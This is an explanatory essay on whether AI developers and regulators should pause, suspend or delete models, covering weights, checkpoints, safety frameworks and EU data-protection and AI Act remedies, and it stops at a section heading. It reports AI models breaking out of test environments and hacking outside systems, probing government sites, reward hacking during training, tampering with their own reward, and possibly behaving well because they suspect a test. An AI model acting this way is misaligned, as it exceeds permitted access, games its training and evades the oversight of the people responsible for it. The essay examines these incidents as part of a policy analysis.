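# Pausing an AI model or destroying it: what happens to weights, data and computing power when developers hold back

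## What an AI developer can pause and what it can destroy

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, and software adjusts the weights until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the weights remain on the disk when nobody is running it. A developer that wants to hold a model back therefore has options ranging from delaying its release by a few weeks to erasing it.

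Public promises to pause mostly concern activities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which explained a slowdown that summer, is an example. It describes a two-week stop in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models meant for customers, a hold on the largest planned run of that kind, and a number of research jobs still waiting for better security. Smaller training runs and tests continued. It does not mention whether the company would keep, seal or erase the weights of Astra, the unreleased model behind much of the worry. Perhaps keeping them was too obvious to mention, since OpenAI intended to release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, and would need the weights to do so.

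When a regulator orders a deletion, by contrast, it names the files the company must destroy, and the company can continue nearly everything else. Comparing a pause with a deletion therefore requires a list of what the developer holds.

### The assets behind a model

The raw data for training is the text, images, code and recordings that the developer has collected, bought or copied. Staff filter and label this material, and the model learns from the processed set that results. A developer that still has the processed set can train again immediately, but one with only the raw data has to rebuild that set first.

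During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If the run crashes, the developer can resume from a checkpoint instead of starting over. Researchers can also go back through the checkpoints to see when some behaviour appeared. Checkpoints complicate deletion, because a developer that erases a model's final weights but keeps a checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through the run has thrown away only about a tenth of the work, and can redo that tenth whenever it likes.

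Many companies keep the final weights, the version they put to use, on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and after that the developer can't restrict access to them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a toolkit for pulling back AI models that turn out to be dangerous, but excludes open models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same reason for delaying an open-weight release: "once weights are released, they can't be recalled," as Analytics Insight quoted him.

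A derived model is one made from another, either by training the original's weights further or by training a new model on the original's outputs. Developers use these methods to make cheaper or more specialised versions of their large models. A derived model has its own weights, stored in a separate file, so erasing the original does not affect it.

Code and training recipes (the settings, the mix of data, the order of the stages) let a developer repeat a training run without having to work out the method again. Logs record what happened during training and what the model did in use. Engineers read them to find faults, and investigators need them after an incident. Logs that contain a model's outputs can also be used as training data, so a developer that deletes a model but keeps its logs may still have what it needs to train a derived model.

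Staff knowledge is the asset that nobody can delete, and it can still leak or be shared deliberately. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that AI developers stop work together whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Under their plan, developers would also stop publishing related research, so that outsiders could not quickly build something similar. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop doing the research.

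Chips supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models. They aren't tied to a particular model, so a cluster that stops training one model can start training another the next day.

### Degrees of restraint

The steps below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is approximate because a developer can combine steps, and losing a data set that it can buy again may set it back less than leaving a finished model in storage for two years.

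Under a release pause, the developer does not offer the model to customers, though it may go on using the model itself. It can end the pause in a day, but the lost time is harder to recover. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that the choice probably had "real commercial consequences". Withdrawing a model after release is more disruptive, because customers have built things on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues, who give those figures, worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is part of many products. They propose, among other things, measures milder than withdrawal, such as caps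 on the number of requests, filters on outputs, and "narrowing", where the developer offers versions of the model fit only for particular jobs.

An internal-use pause stops or limits the developer's own use of the model. This slows research, since laboratories use their newest models to write code and run experiments. To end the pause, the developer must decide to resume use and, in practice, do some engineering. OpenAI resumed internal use of its most advanced systems in October 2026 after tightening security and barring internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

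A training pause stops a run or postpones one. A developer with a recent checkpoint can resume almost exactly where it left off, so again it loses mostly time. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One main purpose of the delay was to improve the security around the model's weights.

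What a training pause covers depends on how it is defined. Alaga and Schuett would include scheduled runs as well as current ones, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the development of similar models, though they leave open how to measure similarity. But they also want the developer to use the pause to make the dangerous model safer, and they suggest fine-tuning as one method. Some training would therefore have to continue during the pause, and the developer would need the weights to do it.

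Sealed storage means keeping the weights in isolation, with no routine use and strict limits on who can reach them. Alaga and Schuett ask for something close to this as soon as a developer discovers a dangerous capability: the developer should contain the model, for instance on machines with no network connection, and step up its defences against leaks and theft, which may one day have to withstand attacks by nation states. The developer can unseal the weights at any time. Until then it pays for the security and gets no revenue from the model, and it still has something worth stealing. (Cutting the power to the machines that host a model, another option in *Deployment corrections*, stops the model from running there but leaves the stored file where it was.)

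Deletion is the step at which a developer starts to lose things permanently. In the full sense, it means erasing an asset and its known copies so that the holder can no longer use it. A developer that deletes training data can often download public web pages again or buy a second copy of a commercial archive, but private photographs from users may be gone. Deleting the data does little to a finished model, because data shapes the weights during training and the model runs without it afterwards. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that this affects incentives, because a firm that is allowed to erase the source files and keep the model keeps most of what it gained by taking them.

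Deleting the weights destroys the model, provided that the checkpoints are deleted too. The developer can then get a comparable model only by training again, which is expensive for a large model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, describes deletion as an exceptionally harsh remedy because it wastes all the compute that went into the model. It contrasts deletion with storage, which would let the company bring the model back if the law changed or the copyright owners agreed to a licence. Even a developer with the data, the code and the money to retrain would probably not get an identical model, because the order of the training examples affects the final weights, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out. A very similar model would be good enough for most commercial purposes, but it might be much less useful to a researcher who wanted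 to know why the original misbehaved.

To destroy a model, a developer also has to find every copy of it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners that have access to the weights, and they found few resources on how to decommission an AI model.

The last step is to delete the derived models too. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) defines disgorgement broadly enough to cover this step, as eliminating both the improperly used data and its effects on any component of a model. A company that has built several products on one parent model could lose several times as much as it would by deleting the parent alone. It also has to know which models descend from which. Afterwards the developer still has its chips and staff, and usually its code, so it can start again if it can find lawful data and pay for the training run.

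### Three kinds of instrument

A voluntary moratorium is a halt that a developer declares, alone or with others, for a set time or until some condition is met. The developer normally decides whether the condition has been met. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Competitors who agree to halt together run a legal risk, because a court might treat their agreement as an unlawful restriction of output. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the size of that risk depends on how firmly they commit.

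A legal order comes from a court or a regulator, and the company cannot lift it on its own. Some orders suspend an activity, while others make a company delete models or algorithms built from wrongly obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed this second remedy, called algorithmic disgorgement, in its 2021 case against the photo-app company Everalbum.

The remaining instrument is a clause in a safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached the "Critical" threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a promise to delete weights that the company could not protect. Such clauses are also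 voluntary, the word Anthropic itself uses in the April version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company can rewrite them. Unlike a moratorium, they are written before the developer knows which model they will apply to.

| Instrument | Training data | Weights and checkpoints | Derived models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | No change | Developer keeps them and stops some uses | Usually no change | Free for other work |
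| Legal order for algorithmic disgorgement | Deletion | Deletion | Deletion, if the order extends to them | No change |
| Safety-framework clause | No change | A halt to training or release; deletion in Anthropic's 2025 policy | Seldom mentioned | Usually no change |

### Dangerous to hold, or wrongly obtained

One reason to want a model destroyed is that it may be dangerous to hold, regardless of how the developer obtained its training data. It might be able to break into computer systems or help somebody make a pathogen, and a thief who copied the weights would have that ability without the developer's safeguards. The case for destruction weakens if security gets good enough, or if the same ability becomes common elsewhere.

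A developer may also have trained a model on photographs, books or personal records that it had no right to use. The complaint then is that the company benefits from the model, which may be entirely harmless to run.

Storing a model securely enough would address the danger it poses, but not the wrong of having trained it on data without the owners' permission. Licences from every owner would not make the model less dangerous, and people disagree about whether licences obtained afterwards could right that wrong. The two concerns also apply to different assets. Someone worried about danger cares about the weights, the checkpoints and any derived model that is still capable, and may not mind if the developer keeps the data. Someone worried about wrongful origin cares first about the data, and then about every model it helped to make, including weak ones.

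Whether AI development as a whole should stop is a separate question. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems.

The leading developers have mostly favoured stopping the risky activity and keeping the model, so that they can study it, repair it and sell it later. Others want officials to make that decision and to suspend a model until its developer has fixed the fault. Some people concerned about theft think a developer should delete weights it cannot protect. Some regulators and legal scholars support destroying models that companies built on unlawful data, whatever those models can do. Others prefer narrower remedies, such as payment,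 restrictions on use, or machine unlearning, which refers to methods that try to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without full retraining. Some people want developers to preserve even retired models.

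## The case for stopping use and keeping the model

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the second half of 2026, and both took for granted that they would keep the weights. They wrote at length about why they were slowing down but said very little about what would happen to the models. The case for keeping a paused model comes partly from their arguments about time, research and competition, and partly from what they did with their stored models.

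### The argument from reversibility

Developers usually have to decide whether to pause on limited evidence. OpenAI, for example, began restricting Astra on 7 August with the announcement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of internal tests, it had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Under its safety framework, a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI did not know whether Astra could do either. If later tests cleared the model, the company would have lost some weeks of work by pausing, whereas it would have lost the model itself by deleting it.

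A rough inequality shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the model turns out to be dangerous and that nobody can fix it, $V$ its value if the developer can eventually use it safely, and $c$ the cost of pausing. While the developer holds the weights, something may also go wrong: a thief may copy them, the model may do damage during testing, or the company may resume too early. Call the probability of such an accident $r$ and the harm from it $L$. Pausing then beats immediate deletion when

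$$(1-p)V > c + rL$$

Even a fairly pessimistic developer has something to gain by waiting. If it sees a 70% chance that the model is beyond repair, it still expects to save 30% of the model's value, and it can always delete the weights later. The trouble is on the right-hand side. For a model that can break into well-defended systems, $L$ could be enormous, so the argument works only if $r$ is tiny, and anybody who makes it is committed to spending heavily on security. (There is also an awkward question about whose costs these are. The company would get much of $V$, and other people would suffer most of $L$.)

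A pause is worth more if the developer can learn something during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was hardly possible in 2023, when people were already proposing a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. On this view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. A company that erased its most worrying models would lose some of the best material for that research.

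Anthropic has used stored weights this way. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, while training a model named Mythos Preview, the company saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn training rewards without doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

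Without any checkpoints, Anthropic would have had to start the run over. But the company repaired the run from the older checkpoint, and could have done so even if it had erased the weights from the three bad days. The episode is therefore better evidence for keeping good versions of a model than for keeping faulty ones.

Keeping a faulty model lets researchers study why it failed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its researchers then began rerunning the models with small changes to the test environment and inspecting their internal activity, partly to learn whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet. Researchers might never be able to determine that from logs alone.

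In a related experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks, where a model had cheated during a real training run or could have. The resulting model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. A second model made up the results of its actions, so nothing real was at risk. When the researchers ran the same security simulations on the weights from before the flawed training, the model misbehaved far less.

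The comparison needs two sets of weights from one model, which is a good reason to keep both. But it also shows that a laboratory can sometimes produce a misaligned model on demand, so the original misaligned model is less valuable than it seems. It is irreplaceable mainly for people who want to know why that particular model misbehaved.

Laboratories also worry about rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Deletion would be worse for the careful developer than a pause, because the developer would have to pay for training again before it could compete, or even do safety research,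 at the same level. In November, Amodei argued more hopefully that a responsible company that leads the market can influence its competitors, because recruits and customers start asking them for the same practices. Amodei conceded that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

The argument that holding back hands the field to less careful developers applies to any pause, and Anthropic used it that way in February. Events that summer weaken it slightly. OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, and within two weeks Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described two companies that seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Two short pauses in one alarming summer are a small sample, but they suggest that a developer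 can pause for a few weeks without handing the field to someone less careful. No developer has tested whether the same is true of deleting a flagship model.

### OpenAI, August and September

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

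The restrictions of 7 August applied to Astra, which had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Outside bodies, including government agencies, were to help test the model. Development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The weights came up only in the list of new controls, where OpenAI promised to encrypt and protect them better, which suggests that it planned to keep them.

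When the two-week pause in reinforcement learning ended, many Astra jobs still had to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the people studying the model's faults were to regain access before other researchers. This is a good example of what laboratories mean when they say that a pause gives them time for safety work.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that research in other areas and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI had not previously paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company wanted to check its safeguards in smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models were aligned before it began the large run it had put on hold. It gave no date for starting that run and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

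OpenAI also made short pauses part of its routine. Its new monitoring system looks for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and pages staff if a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Because false alarms are bound to happen, this rule is tolerable only because a pause can be reversed. No company would agree to delete a model every time its staff took more than 30 minutes to identify a false alarm.

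Critics could point out that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require a pause in development at the Critical threshold, but the company let development continue under tighter security even though it had not ruled out that level for Astra. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. That is a reasonable motive for revising a policy, but it would have been more reassuring if OpenAI had done so before one of its models came close to the threshold.

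On 25 September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models after its agents had repeatedly acted beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume training only with more safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause also covered evaluations and any use of the models with tools, while ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers ran as normal.

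OpenAI resumed work in October, but 北京商报, citing OpenAI's disclosure, reported that the company would not restart the training run behind the latest incident and would begin a new one with more alignment measures. The newspaper did not report what happened to the abandoned run's checkpoints, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed it.

The argument from reversibility fits this case poorly, because the main reason to keep a paused run's weights is that the developer may want to resume, and here it had decided not to. Researchers might still want the checkpoints to find out why the agent misbehaved even though its training already penalised that kind of behaviour. But the commercial reason for keeping them had mostly gone, and if OpenAI did keep them, it was securing a model with a known fault for research alone. If OpenAI had said whether it kept them, outsiders would have learned a good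 deal about how it weighs these considerations.

Three days later, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Presumably the model had to meet the bar, which OpenAI sets, before it could be released. Beaumont does not mention the weights.

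The case for keeping the model is strong here. Customers want persistence up to a point, so it seems better to adjust a model that has slightly too much of it than to destroy the model.

A release pause does little about the danger inside the company, though. The summer's incidents happened during training and testing, before any customer was involved, and some of the models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous model for study has to run it, and if the model tends to attack other computers, researchers will sometimes have to provoke that behaviour.

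OpenAI responded by restricting internal work as well, so the August measures covered research jobs as well as the launch. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments suggests another option, which is to let a model misbehave in a simulation where none of the consequences are real. It is less clear how far researchers can rely on this. Anthropic suspects that its models may have continued to believe that the real internet was a simulation, and a capable model could presumably behave well in a simulation because it suspected a test.

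### Anthropic, August to November

On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. But on August 31, it revealed that it had stopped several things after the incidents of late July.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own security tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it did this to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By the end of August, both kinds of security test had resumed, as had most of the reinforcement learning. Some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or until a better version of the monitoring software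 was ready.

These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's. They apply to individual training environments, and a reviewer can check whether each one has met them. Anthropic did not suggest that the models from the July incidents were themselves unfit to keep.

Anthropic had already tried something similar in the spring, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff used the time to rebuild the system and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, which they fixed before reinstating them. This shows that a pause can reveal faults that a company missed while rushing. But the July incidents happened after the freeze. Anthropic suspects that flaws it had failed to remove were partly responsible, and it admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It also believes that things would have been worse without the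 clean-up, which may well be true, though the only evidence so far comes from simulations.

Around the same time, in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. The change reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the systems that hold model weights or customer data. In terms of the inequality above, Anthropic accepted a higher $c$ to get a lower $r$.

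Nolan quotes a complaint about the August pauses from Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, who hoped that next time companies would act before anything went badly wrong. The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November came closer to what Roon wanted. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that the company would postpone the run further if necessary. The delay moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

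The next model did not exist yet, so there was nothing to delete. But the delay shows how much the laboratories' position depends on guarding weights. Anthropic had once promised to delete weights it could not protect. Now it was accepting a six-week delay in a close race to protect them better, which makes sense only if it intends to keep very capable models for a long time.

Amodei explained the urgency in his September essay. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The Hugging Face attack also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

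The other new measure in November addressed the worry about successors. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and Amodei presented it as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. As Lotz describes it, this internal-use pause covers only that one use, so Anthropic could presumably spend the two weeks testing the model or doing safety research with it. The wait would end on schedule unless somebody found a reason to extend it.

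Two weeks is enough to run a fair number of tests but probably not to repair much, since Anthropic needed several weeks in August just to add monitoring to its riskier environments. The value of the wait depends on what the company would do if a test went badly on day 13, and keeping the weights leaves every option open, including going ahead despite the result.

Amodei also mentioned pausing model launches among the company's voluntary steps, along with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

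On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Altman added in a separate statement, which Landymore quotes, that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. If so, a model that is over the limit this year may be under it in two years. Such a limit gives a developer a reason to put an over-capable model into storage and wait, though neither man drew that conclusion.

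### How long is long enough?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for the future. In her view, pacing means that laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This fits the argument for keeping the model, since a developer can extend a reversible pause for as long as the repairs take.

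Keeping the model can also cut the pause short. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But he told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. A company with a finished model in storage faces both problems, because the model is worth more the sooner it goes on sale, and although tests might justify waiting, nobody yet knows how to do them well.

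Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related complaint to Nolan. Adler called the pauses a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. If so, the companies had not made full use of the time they gained.

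Many of the laboratories' employees seem to share some of this dissatisfaction. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

So the laboratories agree with much of the criticism. Anthropic distinguishes pacing inside a company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs government and industry to coordinate and which outsiders should be able to verify. It claims to have done some of the first and wants a lawful way to do the second. Speaking to reporters in August, Pachocki similarly called for tools to coordinate pacing between laboratories and between countries.

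Neither company takes this as a reason to stop altogether. Amodei's reasons for continuing are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last point. He did not say what evidence would change the company's mind, or what it would then do with its existing models.

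## The case for official suspension until the fault is fixed

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI, but Anthropic itself would judge when that had happened. Supporters of official suspension want a regulator, a court or a minister to make that judgement. The authority would halt a particular use, tell the company what is wrong, and let the use resume after the repair. Most supporters do not want the model destroyed.

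An authority can suspend a model in days, because it does not first have to prove that the company broke the law. A suspension is also easier to justify on thin evidence than a deletion, because officials can lift it later. The company has a reason to cooperate, since it loses money while the model is idle and can get the model back. It would have much less to gain from cooperating if the state had already destroyed the model.

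### Italy, Ireland and Brazil

Data protection authorities have the longest record of suspending AI systems. On 30 March 2023, shortly after ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, had told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

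On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, add an age check and let people object to the use of their data in training. It also had to stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interest", which under EU law lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

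Read literally, the order covered Italians' data wherever OpenAI processed it, including any the model had memorised. But OpenAI kept running the same model in other countries, and the Garante did not make it retrain or delete the model. OpenAI also did not fix everything. When asked for a way to correct false statements about people, it said correction was technically impossible for the time being and offered to erase the data on request.

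The formal case took far longer. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Supporters of suspension can fairly say that Italians had their privacy notice and objection form within a month, whereas the fine took about 20 months and was then overturned. OpenAI could answer that it lost four weeks of business in a dispute whose eventual penalty was annulled.

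From 7 May 2024, X used European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for most EU purposes because X has its European base in Dublin, had to apply to the High Court for an urgent order in August. On 8 August, X undertook to stop using the posts it had processed up to the start of that month. It made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, which ended the proceedings.

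That settled what X could do with the posts, but the regulator did not announce the deletion of any Grok model, and xAI released Grok-2 within a week of the first undertaking. Anything a model had learned from almost three months of posts presumably stayed in its weights. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had used such posts lawfully.

Meta stopped earlier, before training began. It had planned to start using the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe in late June 2024, but announced a pause on 14 June after talks with the Irish regulator. It had no model to delete, since it had not yet trained one on these posts, and it continued with other data during the pause. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to block the training, accepting on a preliminary review that Meta could rely on legitimate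 interest. Meta began training on the posts four days later, with clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details.

On 2 July 2024, about a week after Meta's equivalent policy took effect in Brazil, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI or face a fine of 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) a day. The fine was trivial for Meta, but the company also switched off some generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it simpler to object, and leave out the data of under-18s until the authority reached a decision on that data.

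| Case | What stopped | Deletion | Existing models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Use of the service in Italy | No model; some personal data on request | Ran in other countries | Four weeks |
| Ireland and Grok, 2024 | Training on certain European posts | None announced | Stayed in use | Permanent for those posts |
| Meta in the EU, 2024–2025 | Planned training on users' posts | None | Stayed in use | Just over 11 months |
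| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Training on Brazilians' data | No model | Stayed in use, with some features off in Brazil | About two months |

Meta's two cases are the strongest evidence for suspension, because the regulators acted before the training or soon after the policy began. In the Grok case, a similar order came late and could only stop further use of the posts. Suspending the use of *data* is therefore a strong remedy before a training run but a fairly weak one afterwards.

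Suspension also depends on the company wanting something from the country. The Garante had little to offer the Chinese developer DeepSeek in return for compliance when it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. DeepSeek had already told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its main model was also open-weight, so Italians could keep running it whatever happened to the app.

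### When a European regulator may order a model erased

After the Grok case, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, for common rules. The Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, deals with companies that used personal data unlawfully to develop a model.

Regulators can choose from a range of corrective measures. They may fine the company, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the part of the data set that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, they may order the company to erase the whole data set, the model, or both. Such an order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may take into account what the company could do to repair the fault itself, such as retraining. Erasing the model is thus available, but only when narrower measures would not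 do. (The US Federal Trade Commission has been readier to order deletion.)

Whether the company may lawfully use the model later depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board sets a demanding test for concluding that it does not. Both the chance of extracting people's data from the model and the chance of obtaining it through ordinary questions, even by accident, must be insignificant, taking account of all the means somebody might reasonably use.

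If a model still contains personal data and the company that developed it goes on to use it, regulators must decide case by case whether development and use had separate purposes, and how far the unlawful development affects whether the later use is lawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the original breach may count against it. A different company using the model should check appropriately how the developer obtained the data, including whether a court or regulator has already found a breach. A business that only bought access to a chatbot would not have to investigate as deeply as one whose use posed high risks to people.

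The most lenient treatment applies when the developer makes the model truly anonymous before using it. EU data protection law then no longer covers the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. If the developer later feeds in new personal data, the law applies to that processing separately.

Critics of unlawful training will see a loophole here, because a developer could take the data, train the model, clean up afterwards and keep the product. The regulator can still punish the original taking, and the fine could be large. The size of the loophole depends on whether developers can pass the anonymity test with a large language model, which is more a technical question than a legal one. For someone who favours suspension, the Board's approach makes good sense because it gives a company that has used data unlawfully a reason to repair the model instead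 of defending it.

### The EU AI Act stops at the market

Regulators can use data protection law against a dangerous model only if personal data is at stake. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a model's provider to comply with its duties under the Act and, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU, to take measures to reduce a risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

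A provider that ignores a Commission request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission has been able to make these requests since 2 August 2026, but providers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mostly postponed rules for high-risk systems and did not change the measures listed in Article 93.

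None of the listed measures requires a provider to erase its own copy. The Act defines recall for AI systems (products built on models) as getting the system returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. It defines withdrawal as preventing a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market. It has no separate definitions for models, but if the same meanings apply, the provider would still have the weights after a fully successful recall. The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a developer could keep working on a model it had never released.

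The Commission might instead be able to act on the stored copy by asking the provider to reduce risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, so such a request could include tighter security for the weights. A request to erase them would be harder to justify. Erasure arguably reduces risk too, but it would be strange for a general phrase to grant so drastic a power when the list next to it names milder ones, and the provider would surely challenge the request.

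### Eighteen days without Fable 5

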